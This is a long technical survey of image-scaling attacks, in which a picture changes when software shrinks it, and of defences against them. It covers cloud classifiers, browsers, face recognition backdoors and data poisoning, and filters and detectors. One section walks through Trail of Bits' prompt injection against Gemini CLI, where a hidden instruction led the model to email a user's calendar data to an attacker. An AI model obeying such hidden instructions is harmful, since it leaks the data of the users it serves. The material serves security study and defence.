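Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions with the researchers. The paper does not include a retest. In later studies of commercial services, Zou and colleagues instead exploited mistakes by the models, and Xia and Chen tested transparency. It is therefore unclear whether the four services still resize images in a way that lets an attacker hide a second picture.

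### Resized pictures in web browsers

In a web browser, a person may see the resized image while a content filter examines the original. Xiao and colleagues tested versions of Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari from that time. They had made their sheep picture for OpenCV's bilinear method, but resizing it in a browser could also change what it showed.

Xiao and colleagues suggest two ways to abuse this. A drug dealer could post an advertisement that looks harmless at full size but shows the drugs at the size used by a particular phone. A fraudster could send two parties the same scanned contract, knowing that their browsers would display different terms. They did not try either scheme, and both require the attacker to predict each viewer's browser, screen and zoom level. Someone who controls a website can instead use a script to send different pictures to different browsers,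 so a disguised image would be more useful on a platform that accepts pictures but not scripts.

### A developer who was safe by luck

In 2020, a security specialist tried an image-scaling attack on Husky AI, an image recognition system he had built. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* describes how he hid a picture of a husky in a larger image. The husky appeared when he reduced the image to 128 × 128 pixels with OpenCV's default settings. Strange dots were visible up close in the full-size file, but they were not noticeable in a smaller view.

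The attack did not work on Husky AI because the system resized images with PIL, the Python library now known as Pillow. An early version had used OpenCV with its default settings. The developer had changed libraries without knowing that this would affect the system's security.

This does not prove that PIL was safe in general. Programmers who called Pillow 6.0 directly got the vulnerable nearest-neighbour method by default. Embrace The Red does not state which PIL version or interpolation method Husky AI used, or describe an attack image made for PIL. An image made for OpenCV can fail on another library just because that library reads different pixels.

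Accidental protection is also easy to lose, because a developer who does not know that the choice of library matters might switch back to OpenCV for speed.

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

AI assistants may also shrink large images. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes attacks that exploit this. The hidden content was text addressed to the model. In this technique, called prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

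The firm reports that the attack worked on six products and interfaces:

- Gemini CLI, a program that lets people use Google's Gemini models by typing commands
- Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out models on Google's cloud
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Trail of Bits first had to identify each system's resizing method. The researchers submitted test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges, because each method distorts such patterns differently. For example, one method may blur an edge, while another adds a faint halo. From these distortions, the researchers could typically identify both the method and the library's version of it, which was not possible with Hu and colleagues' coloured grids.

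Trail of Bits' technique for bicubic resizing needs a picture with large dark areas, so an attacker cannot use just any photograph. The firm did not test how many people would notice the changes to the picture.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless. Resizing the image revealed an instruction, and Gemini sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI offered no preview, so the user could not see what the model had received. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the resized one, which may have falsely reassured users.

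### The resizing flaw and the approval setting

Resizing hid the instruction, but Gemini's access to the calendar and permission to send email came through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Gemini CLI communicated with Zapier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The connection's "trust" setting was on, so Gemini CLI used Zapier's tools without asking the user to confirm each action.

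Trail of Bits describes this as the default configuration for the Zapier connection, but according to the Gemini CLI documentation, "trust" is off by default. Both can be correct if the Zapier configuration turned the setting on. The documentation does not include the date the current default took effect, so it is not evidence of a fix.

The table shows, by inference from the demonstration, how the two weaknesses combine.

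| | The user must approve tool calls | Tool calls run automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction visible at full size | The user can notice the instruction and can refuse the action | The user can notice the instruction before submitting the image |
| Instruction visible only after resizing | The user can refuse the action but may not know what prompted it | The user has no warning |

The approval setting matters more for the harm in this case. If approval had been required, the user could have rejected an unexpected email containing calendar data. Because approval was automatic, even a visible instruction could have caused the same loss if the user had not examined the image. Trail of Bits notes that other researchers had already used prompt injection to steal data through coding assistants. The firm considers limits on what a model may do without confirmation a stronger defence than changes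 to image processing.

Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes another safeguard of this kind. The program does not connect to any MCP servers in an untrusted folder, so a hidden instruction there could not have used Zapier. Once the user trusts the folder, all functions become available again. People have good reason to trust the folders they work in every day, so this safeguard helps mainly with unfamiliar material. It also leaves the image resizing unchanged.

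Google's response is less clear. Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a comment from Google. Trail of Bits lists the work among its 2025 disclosures and names Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark as the affected parties, but the entry does not mention a reply or a fix. It is therefore uncertain whether Google has changed how Gemini and Vertex AI resize images.

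The demonstration is good evidence that the attack could work on a real product, but it does not show how reliably, because Trail of Bits does not report how many images the researchers tried or how often a model ignored the hidden instruction. The six products and interfaces come from only two companies, and five of them are Google's. Trail of Bits says the problem extends "far beyond" these systems but does not identify the others.

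The post describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. The abstract of a later talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), makes a broader claim of unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. Like the post, it gives no success rates. The speakers also planned to cover audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

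### Hidden text at different image sizes

Unlike the Trail of Bits post, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* reports success rates. The researchers tested whether models reported hidden words only after an image shrank from 512 × 512 pixels. They shrank the images themselves, so the study does not show that any of the services would reduce an image as far as 64 × 64.

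Each model had to describe the image and report any text it could see. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the answer without seeing the image and decided whether it contained the hidden words. Let *b*₅₁₂ be 1 if the model reported the words at full size and 0 if it did not, and let *b*₆₄ be the same for the small version. The success rate over *N* images was

(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *b*₅₁₂) · *b*₆₄.

This criterion measures disagreement between two answers from the same model. The researchers explicitly do not claim that people would overlook the words, so an image could count as a success and still fail the concealment condition.

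At 64 × 64 pixels, the success rates for the four models were similar. The differences were greater at 128 × 128.

| Model | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |

At 224 × 224 and 336 × 336 pixels, no model exceeded 10.7%. The full-size images were the same throughout, so the decline came from models finding the words less often in the larger versions.

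During training, the researchers selected images according to the answers of another model, Qwen2.5-VL, and they fixed the final set before testing, so the images were not tuned to the four models. This makes the results more convincing than those of an attack that adjusts each image until a particular model gives the desired answer. Special training accounted for only part of the effect, since an existing image generator that can embed text-like patterns reached an average of 41.1% without it.

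The test with web agents is harder to interpret. The researchers displayed each image at 512 × 512 pixels on a web page and told the agent to identify any hidden text, which an ordinary user would rarely ask for. The page also contained six ordinary controls and ten elements that counted as the attacker's, so an agent could trigger one of the ten while exploring the page. This may explain why some agents triggered them even in the baseline runs.

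Resizing alone may not explain why the agent based on Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases. In the earlier test, the same model found the words at 512 × 512 pixels in at most 46% of cases, because it missed them in every case counted as a success. Either the agent's software changed the size of the image, or the request to look for hidden text made the model more likely to find it. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

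### From individual services to a general rate

Tests on live services can reveal combinations of conditions that a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce. The calendar theft depended on Google's image processing, Zapier's connection and a permission setting, and a test of the resizer alone would have missed the last two. The tests also show that keeping the resizing settings secret offers limited protection, since researchers inferred them from answers that any customer could obtain.

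These tests do not show what share of services is vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues chose four well-known providers and succeeded with all of them. Even if they had chosen the four at random, the true share could have been as low as about 47% at a 95% confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. Trail of Bits names only systems where the attack worked, so its list cannot give a rate. Xia and Chen's study of 100 systems comes closer to giving one for transparency attacks, because it also reports the exceptions. The tests also do not show how often attackers upload such files, because researchers supplied the images.

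Test results can become outdated because a provider can change the resizer on its servers at any time, and customers may not notice. Resubmitting an old attack image does not reliably show whether the vulnerability has been fixed, because an image made for 224 × 224 pixels may fail on a service that now uses 256 × 256 with the same vulnerable method. To retest properly, testers have to infer the current settings again and build new images for them.

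## Whether these attacks can open a face recognition system

No published study appears to show an image-scaling attack getting someone past a deployed face recognition system. Xiao and colleagues deceived cloud services that labelled whatever picture they received. Those services did not align a face, check for liveness or compare the face with a stored template, as a face recognition system does. An attacker could try to insert a crafted image at four points.

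| Entry point | Does the attacker control the pixels? | Who else sees the image? | What a resizing attack adds to openly using another person's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera at a door | No | Possibly a guard | Nothing |
| Photograph uploaded for a remote identity check | Yes, if the service accepts files | Checking software, sometimes a reviewer | Very little |
| Enrolment database | Yes, if the office accepts files | Staff who review enrolments | Concealment from those staff |
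| Training set | Yes, for an insider or outside contributor | Data labellers | Concealment from labellers, if the operator trains its own model |

### The door camera and the uploaded photograph

An attacker at a door can change what the camera sees but has no image file to alter, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions does not survive capture by the camera. Holding up a picture of an authorised employee is a presentation attack, which works best if the picture shows the employee plainly. Disguising the picture would not help the attacker get past a guard, who would object to a visitor holding up any photograph.

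Remote identity checks usually compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Some services accept an uploaded file. If a service takes the picture in its own app instead, the attacker needs an injection attack.

An impostor who has a scan of a stolen passport can upload a photograph of its owner. The software finds a match, and a reviewer also sees the same person in both pictures. A disguised file that showed the reviewer a different face would only create suspicion. The main obstacle is the liveness check, and hiding a face in a still picture does not make it look live. Disguise could help in the less common case where the reviewer expects to see the impostor's own face, for example because the applicant will later collect a card in person.

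### How much of a face the software reads

Recognition models commonly take an aligned face crop of 112 × 112 pixels. *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) and *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) both study complete processing chains and use this size. The scaling ratio therefore depends on the width of the face in the photograph, and only indirectly on the size of the whole photograph. If the region that becomes the crop is *w* pixels wide, the ratio β is *w*/112, and a resizer with a fixed kernel width σ reads at most a fraction (112σ/*w*)² of the pixels in that region.

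| Width of the face region | Scaling ratio | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear, fixed width | Bicubic, fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 pixels | 1.6 | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| 224 pixels | 2.0 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 pixels | 3.6 | 8% | 31% | 100% |
| 560 pixels | 5.0 | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| 900 pixels | 8.0 | 1.5% | 6% | 25% |

When a face is 900 pixels wide, bilinear resizing ignores about 94% of its pixels, which makes it easier for an attacker to preserve the visible face. It can read every pixel of a face 180 pixels wide, and starts to skip pixels once the width exceeds 224, twice the side of the crop. In Quiring and colleagues' user study, most attacks went unnoticed at scaling ratios above 5, which corresponds here to a face region more than 560 pixels wide.

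Cameras at doors seldom provide such large faces. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 1.4 metres at the visitor's distance, a face 16 centimetres wide takes up about 220 pixels. A passport-style print 35 millimetres wide is about 413 pixels wide when scanned at 300 dots per inch, and a face that fills 60% of that width is about 250 pixels wide. A phone photograph can measure 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, so a face in an uploaded file can easily be more than 900 pixels wide, even if the attacker does not enlarge it.

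A face crop may still be vulnerable even if the developer has chosen a safe resizing function, because alignment rotates, shifts and shrinks the face in one operation. Le Roux and colleagues aligned faces with *warp_affine*, a function from the image library Kornia. Such functions usually combine only the few pixels around each sampling point, however much they shrink the picture. Developers can avoid the problem by first shrinking a large photograph with area averaging until the face is close to its final size, and then aligning it.

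### Why alignment makes the sampling points hard to predict

A plain resizer places its sampling points based only on the image size, which the attacker knows. Face recognition software aligns the face, so its sampling points depend on the positions of the eyes and other landmarks.

A small error in predicting the landmarks can make the software miss the pixels the attacker prepared. In Le Roux and colleagues' setup, the eyes land at 30% and 70% of the crop's width. In a face region 900 pixels wide, they are 360 pixels apart, and the sampling points are about 8 pixels apart. If the software places one eye 2 pixels higher than the attacker expected, the sampling grid rotates by about a third of a degree. Sampling points 450 pixels from the centre of rotation then move by 2.5 pixels. A bilinear kernel covers only 2 pixels in each direction, so at those points the software reads none of the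 prepared pixels.

The landmarks come from another resized copy of the photograph. Le Roux and colleagues' detectors take images of 640 × 640 pixels, so in a photograph 3,000 pixels wide, one pixel of the detector's copy spans almost 5 original pixels. The attacker's changes may also affect where the detector finds the eyes, which would move the sampling points the attacker designed them for. The liveness check in the same system takes a 224 × 224 crop and samples the file differently again.

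Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how much alignment disturbs a related attack, in which people add adversarial perturbations to their own photographs to avoid recognition. Of the 13 published methods they examined, only one was tested on faces that had been detected and aligned. Most of the others were tested on whole photographs that had been resized or on a box cropped around the face.

The researchers put 1,000 protected photographs through a realistic chain of detection, alignment and cropping. With a standard method, the share of photographs that escaped recognition fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. With their own method, it fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The difference came mostly from how fine the added patterns were. When they moved the sampling grid by half an output pixel, the standard method lost up to 55.5 percentage points and their own lost at most 3.5.

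An image-scaling attack should be even more sensitive than the standard method, although Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test one. At a scaling ratio of 8, half an output pixel is 4 original pixels, so a bilinear resizer would miss the hidden picture entirely.

Alignment is less of an obstacle to an attacker who has a copy of the software. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in their calculations, their success rate rose by 24 to 58 points on recognition models they had not used to design the changes, including a commercial one. Their main results are for avoiding recognition, but opening a door requires impersonation. For impersonation, they found that alignment caused no clear drop in success once they had set the match thresholds correctly.

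*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) examines how an unknown face detector and an unknown interpolation method affect such attacks. According to a summary by Parlayıcı and colleagues, the choice of detector affected the attacks, but the interpolation method did not when the software sampled the same region at the same scale. An image-scaling attack depends on the detector and also on the interpolation method, because that method determines which pixels affect the scaled image.

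Cropping software can also let strangers in without any attack. Many methods in Parlayıcı and colleagues' survey used the same four match thresholds, copied from paper to paper since 2021. These thresholds produced false matches at about the intended rate of 1% on aligned crops, but at 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. An operator who changes the cropping step should therefore set the threshold again.

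### The enrolment photograph

Disguising an image is most useful at enrolment, where a person may approve the full-size picture while software computes the template from a small crop. A clerk who knows an employee would reject an undisguised picture of an outsider submitted under that employee's name. But an employee helping the outsider might email the office a file that looks like the employee at full size and shows the outsider after resizing. The system would then store the outsider's template under the employee's name.

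Staff review is a weak defence against a well-made attack image. Few respondents in Kelly and colleagues' survey noticed the tampering, although they were looking at pictures of cats and dogs rather than checking identities.

A practical drawback of the attack is that the employee no longer matches the stored record if the hidden face completely replaces their own. Unless the system stores several photographs of each person, it would turn the employee away at the door, and the employee might have to explain why. If the system uses one-to-one verification, the outsider also has to claim the employee's identity, for example with a borrowed card.

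Other methods can make one photograph pass for two people. Chick's *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* describes work at the security company McAfee on a passport-style picture that looks like an accomplice but that the software matches to the attacker. The researchers trained an image generator on 1,500 video stills of each person and used a recognition model to reject pictures that did not match as intended. They used open-source software, with an ordinary camera in place of a passport scanner, and had not yet tried the method on a real passport system.

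Such a picture is more likely to survive printing, scanning and alignment because it does not depend on a resizer's sampling points. But it does depend on the recognition model, and a picture made for one model may not deceive another. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research told TechTalks that an image-scaling attack is more practical than attacks that require full access to the model, but less practical than those that require no knowledge of the target.

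An organisation can close this entry point by photographing people on site with its own camera. If it has to accept files, it can show reviewers the aligned crop from which the software computes the template, so that they see the outsider's face.

### An insider and the training pictures

TechTalks describes an employee who hides an outsider's face in training pictures. The example applies to a classifier with one class for each authorised person. If the employee tampers with some of the photographs labelled "Alice", the model may learn to put both Alice's face and the outsider's in that class.

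The article does not report an experiment. The closest published test seems to be in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023). As in the *Decamouflage* example of the administrator and the black-framed glasses, its training files hid pictures of other people with a trigger, rather than one outsider's face.

Earlier image-scaling attacks needed a separate file for each likely input size, but Wang and colleagues hid pictures for up to five sizes in a single file. They tested a backdoor attack on three image collections, including PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, and report that six attack files were enough in the face recognition test.

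This result makes the insider scenario more plausible for a company that trains its own classifier on large photographs. But covering several sizes does not solve the alignment problem, because rotation and shifts move the sampling points even when the final size is known. An insider may be able to look up the software's settings, as Quiring and Rieck point out, but could not predict a random crop.

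The scenario matters much less if the company uses a fixed, pretrained recogniser, because that model is not trained on the employees' photographs. A tampered picture of Alice can corrupt her stored template, but it cannot change how the model processes anyone else's face.

Tampering with the supplier's training data would not give the insider the same result either. The people in that data are usually not the customer's employees, so the model has no "Alice" class to which the attacker could add another face. The attacker would need a backdoor that works for people absent from the training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for classifiers performed poorly on recognisers of this type. To plant one that worked, they changed the training procedure, which someone who can only contribute pictures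 cannot do.

Attackers can also hide tampering without relying on resizing. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes triggers such as make-up, hats and glasses, which look natural in a photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes an attack on the training data of liveness checks. The attack embeds features of a fake face in pictures of live faces without visibly changing them, so that the trained check accepts certain fakes.

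### Backdoors in complete face recognition systems

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in one model could defeat a complete system. They combined two face detectors, two liveness checks and five recognisers into 20 systems, and tried 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one compromised model. An insider enrols while wearing a trigger, and an attacker who wears the same trigger later matches the insider's record. None of the scenarios involved an image-scaling attack.

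In one attack that works through preprocessing, the researchers trained a detector to report eye, nose and mouth positions turned by 30 degrees whenever it found the trigger, which made the alignment software rotate the face wrongly. The liveness check and the recogniser were sound, but they had not been trained on such distorted crops, and the recogniser often gave different people similar templates.

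The researchers measured success with a survival rate, the product of three shares: the faces the detector finds, those that pass the liveness check, and the pairs of different people that the recogniser then matches. The table gives results for one of the 20 systems. The detector found at least 94% of the faces in every row.

| Compromised part | Trigger | Passed the liveness check | Matched a different person with the same trigger | Survival rate |
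|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, wrong landmarks | Wave pattern over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, wrong landmarks | Small patch | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, reports a false face | Wave pattern | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
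| Recogniser | Wave pattern over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Recogniser | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | Specially designed mask | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The results vary widely. Most of the highest success rates came from a wave pattern laid digitally over the whole face, which would be difficult to wear in front of a camera. With a small patch, a compromised recogniser matched almost every pair it received, but the liveness check had already stopped about four fifths of the faces.

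The survival rate can overstate an attack's chance of success because it counts the liveness check once, while both the insider and the attacker have to pass it. People can also try again, which the rate doesn't reflect, so it can understate their overall chance. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 19.8%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 67%, so limiting failed attempts is useful even against an attack that usually fails.

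Some triggers also worked as physical objects. When the researchers printed the pattern that makes a compromised detector report a false face, the survival rate exceeded 95%. Printed patterns for the wrong-landmark attack were less stable, and the detector switched between correct and wrong positions. They also trained a recogniser to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people with it over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of pictures from the same day but only about 20% for pairs from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower rate is the relevant one for an attacker who uses the door weeks after the insider enrolled.

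Le Roux and colleagues also showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a recogniser by tampering with its training data, without the control over training that Voth and colleagues needed. The recogniser learned the patch reliably when 0.05% of the training images carried it, but failed to learn it at 0.01%.

The patch produced matches in 97.8% of pairs when the researchers had put it on pictures of random people and relabelled them all as one person. With correct labels, it did so in only 4.1% of pairs, even though far more of the images carried the patch. A labeller could notice that the relabelled pictures show different people. An image-scaling attack could in principle hide this, but the training software in these experiments cropped pictures at random. Suppliers also often train on face pictures that are already aligned and shrunk, which leaves a resizing attack nothing to exploit.

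A backdoor that let an attacker match many ordinary users would be more dangerous because it would need no insider. The researchers tried to build one, but it succeeded in at most 15.2% of cases, even when they tested the recogniser on its own.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks on training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system they want to enter. It proposes the mask in the last row of the table, which does not require a tampered model. The objection is strong for an outsider who wants to enter one particular building, but weaker for a dishonest supplier of data or models, the attacker Le Roux and colleagues have in mind.

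In all the attacks in the table, the insider has to enrol with the trigger. Staff who supervise enrolment can refuse photographs with masks, unusual glasses or objects near the face, but software may not reject them. In a preliminary test, Le Roux and colleagues added a program that rejects poor face pictures, and it accepted between 70% and 90% of the faces with triggers. Their liveness checks were fairly simple because they had no access to the best commercial ones, so a good commercial system might stop more of these attacks.

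### Fingerprints and irises

Fingerprint and iris systems usually capture images with their own sensors, so a visitor cannot normally choose the pixel values. The dimensions of these images also help an attacker less than those of large face photographs.

Fingerprint scanners commonly record 500 pixels per inch. Many matching programs find the points where ridges end or divide, and work at or near that resolution. A neural network may shrink the image. Reducing a print from 500 pixels high to 224 gives a scaling ratio of about 2.2, at which a fixed bilinear kernel can read up to 80% of the pixels.

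Iris software typically unwraps the ring around the pupil into a rectangle. If the iris has a radius of 100 pixels and the pupil a radius of 40, the ring is 60 pixels deep and its outer edge is about 628 pixels long. Unwrapping it to 512 × 64 pixels barely reduces it, so the software skips few pixels. The sampling points also depend on where the software finds the edges of the pupil and iris, so they are as hard to predict as those in an aligned face.

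These calculations do not rule out an attack on a system that accepts image files, particularly at enrolment. A larger image would raise the ratio, so an operator should reject files whose resolution differs from the approved sensor's.

### What official tests cover

ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for detecting presentation attacks. In its tests, a laboratory presents fakes to the sensor and reports how often the system mistakes each type for a live person. An image-scaling attack in an uploaded file bypasses the sensor, so a good result in this test is no evidence that the system resizes images safely.

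CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers injection attacks, and ISO/IEC 25456 is the corresponding international project. Such tests mainly check whether the system detects that an image did not come from the genuine camera. A system that detects this rejects the image, whatever is hidden inside. Otherwise, the attacker can inject an undisguised picture or video of the victim, so the resizer doesn't affect the outcome in either case. Injection detection tests are of little use to an office that openly accepts photographs by email, because it has no camera signal to protect.

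The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for proving identity online in Special Publication 800-63, whose current version covers both presentation attacks and forged or injected media. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation measures how often face recognition software confuses different people or fails to match pictures of the same person, and a companion programme includes tests for fakes and morphs.

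Developers submit complete programs to these evaluations, so NIST runs each program's own detection, alignment and resizing. The accuracy figures therefore include ordinary preprocessing errors. They do not show how a program would handle a file designed around its sampling points, because testing that requires separate attack images for each program. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes an academic competition that is closer in subject, but the competition concerns adversarial attacks and does not certify products.

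An operator can check the resizing without attack images. The vendor or the operator's engineers shrink large test photographs with area averaging, align them to the same landmarks, and compare the results with the system's crops. Fine stripes and checkerboards on the test photographs make aliasing easy to spot. The testers should repeat the comparison at several face sizes and after every software update. They should also test the enrolment software, which may use a different library from the software at the door.

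## How well the defences hold in tests

Some defences stop a hidden picture from appearing after resizing, and others detect the attack image. Either kind may work against ordinary attack images but fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the image to evade it.

### Attacks designed for safe resizers

Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods read so many pixels that participants noticed every ordinary attack on them. To make the attack less visible, Quiring and colleagues let it change only two old pixels freely for each new pixel in a row or column, and the others by at most 10 grey levels. They tested 120 pairs of images for each method, at scaling ratios between 4 and 5.

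The success rate fell to 0% for bilinear resizing and 0.83% (one image in 120) for bicubic. That image showed obvious traces of the target. In most of the other cases, the problem had no solution. A calculation for bilinear resizing shows why. In a row resized at a ratio of 4.5, the two old pixels with the most weight supply only about 40% of a new pixel. If both have the value 200 and the attacker turns them black, the new pixel darkens by about 79 grey levels. The small changes to the other pixels add about 6, so the attacker cannot darken the new pixel by 120.

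Area averaging required new attacks because it works on rectangular blocks instead of rows and columns. One attack spread the change over all the pixels in a block. The other turned pixels black or white one at a time until the block had the right average. Both produced the target's label every time, but they largely overwrote the source. The average similarity between source and attack image was 8.6 dB for the first attack (a typical difference of about 95 grey levels) and 6.7 dB for the second (about 118 grey levels). The second attack usually changed around half the pixels. Even in the five images with the fewest changes, the source was no longer recognisable.

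The researchers then made the attack easier by choosing, for each target, the source image closest to it. In the 100 best pairs, the averages rose to 16 and 12 dB. They counted an attack as a failure below 15 dB. The first average is just above that threshold, but when they inspected the images, they could see the target in all of them. They did not repeat their user study for area averaging.

The noise that remains after safe resizing can still make the classifier give a wrong label, although not the one the attacker wanted.

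### Repairing the pixels a resizer reads

For developers who have to keep a vulnerable resizer, Quiring and colleagues built a selective median filter that repairs the image before resizing. It works as follows:

1. The software uses the resizing method and the image sizes to work out which pixels the resizer will read.
2. It places a window around each of these pixels, with sides twice the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 7.14, the window measures about 14 × 14 pixels.
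3. It ignores the other pixels in the window that the resizer will read, because the attacker may have changed them too.
4. It replaces the central pixel with the median, or middle value, of the remaining pixels.
5. The original resizer shrinks the repaired image.

A faster version, the selective random filter, picks one of the remaining pixels at random instead of calculating the median.

With either filter in place, no ordinary attack image produced its target. The table shows how often the classifier then gave the same label as it would for the untouched picture. The ranges cover seven combinations of library and resizing method.

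| Images | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 99.6% to 100% | 88.1% to 97.7% |
| Clean images | 98.9% to 99.6% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

The results for clean images matter most to a service that is rarely attacked. In the worst combination, the random filter would change the result for about 1,090 of every 10,000 ordinary uploads, compared with about 110 for the median filter.

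Both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour resizing but ran almost ten times as fast as the VGG19 classifier. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, so large photographs take longest. Face recognition software would also have to recalculate the sampling points for every aligned face.

An adaptive attacker has to change the surrounding pixels as well. Suppose seven of them have the values 190, 195, 198, 200, 202, 205 and 210, so the median is 200. To lower the median to 80, the attacker must change four pixels by between 110 and 120 grey levels each. In the tests, the median filter largely withstood attacks until the attacker could change 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces. Participants in a second user study noticed the attack in the vast majority of cases. The random filter required even more changes,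 because the attacker had to make the filter likely to pick the desired value.

Quiring and colleagues could not give a general guarantee for the median filter, because the changes an attacker must make depend on how far the desired value is from the median. In the example, an attacker whose desired value is 198 instead of 80 only has to change one pixel by 2 grey levels.

### When any wrong label will do

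Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, exploited this weakness. They made adversarial examples rather than hiding a second picture, and used the resizer to reduce the changes needed. They treated the resizer, the defence and the model as one system that returned only a label, and assumed that the attacker had already inferred the resizer and the defence from earlier queries.

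Gao and colleagues built on existing methods such as HopSkipJump, which starts with an image that the model mislabels and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. At each step, the attacker submits copies with random noise added and uses the labels to estimate the best direction. In a large image, much of this noise falls on pixels that the resizer ignores. Gao and colleagues therefore generated the noise at the model's input size and calculated which changes to the large image would produce that noise after resizing.

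The median filter initially slowed the search, because changing a pixel often doesn't change the median. In their own calculations, the researchers replaced the median with a weighted average of the middle values, which responds to more of the changes. The system under attack still used the median filter.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 × 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear method reduced to 224 × 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. The scaling ratio of 3 favoured the attacker, because at that ratio the method uses only one pixel in nine. An attack counted as a success only if the typical change was at most about two thirds of a grey level. The table gives the success rates for HopSkipJump.

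| Image and defence | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small image, no resizing | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Large image, no defence | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Large image, median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |

The median filter removed most of the advantage the attacker gained from resizing. After 20,000 queries, the attack's success rate was still 14 percentage points higher than without resizing. A second attack, Sign-OPT, gave similar results.

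Making a small adversarial example first and then hiding it in a large image was much less effective than the joint attack. Without a defence, the joint attack did better with 5,000 queries than the two-step version did with 20,000. The adversarial examples were only just different enough to change the label, so a slight error in hiding them could restore the correct label.

The random filter withstood attack. Averaged over many random choices, it gives every pixel in a window the same weight, as area averaging does, so the attacker has no especially influential pixels to exploit. In further tests that gave the attacker full access to the model, area averaging and Pillow's bilinear method made attacking a large image no more effective than attacking a small one, though the model could still make mistakes on ordinary adversarial examples.

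The results of the two studies are compatible because the attackers had different goals.

| Defence | Can the attacker hide a chosen picture? | Does resizing help to disguise an adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a vulnerable resizer | Yes | Yes |
| Median filter | Not without visible traces | Yes, but less |
| Random filter | Not without visible traces | No |
| Area averaging or Pillow's bilinear method | Not without visible traces | No |

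A median filter may therefore be enough to keep a hidden wolf out of a training set, but it may not protect a content filter, where any wrong label may help the attacker. It is unclear how well it works against impostors. Gao and colleagues tested pictures of faces, but their model only decided whether a person's mouth was slightly open. They also cropped the faces beforehand, so they did not test whether the attack still works after face detection and alignment.

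They also attacked Tencent's commercial image service with 100 photographs, sending 3,000 queries for each at a cost of $1.18. They allowed changes twice as large as in the ImageNet test and succeeded with 51.7% of large images and 21.8% of small ones. The difference suggests that the service still used a vulnerable resizer, although Tencent had confirmed the problem to Xiao and colleagues in 2019. A service could make such attacks more expensive by limiting how many near-identical images a customer can submit.

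### Detecting crafted files

Prevention can stop an attack without anyone noticing it, so an operator who wants to find the person supplying poisoned images needs a detector. Detection also suits one-time checks of an image collection and products whose resizer the customer cannot change.

After Quiring and Rieck had weakened Xiao and colleagues' early detector, which was based on brightness histograms, *Decamouflage* rejected colour histograms and proposed three other checks:

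- Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare it with the original.
- Replace each pixel with the darkest value nearby, which tends to expose the hidden picture, and compare the result with the original.
- Count the bright points in the image's frequency spectrum. An ordinary image usually has one, while an attack image has several.

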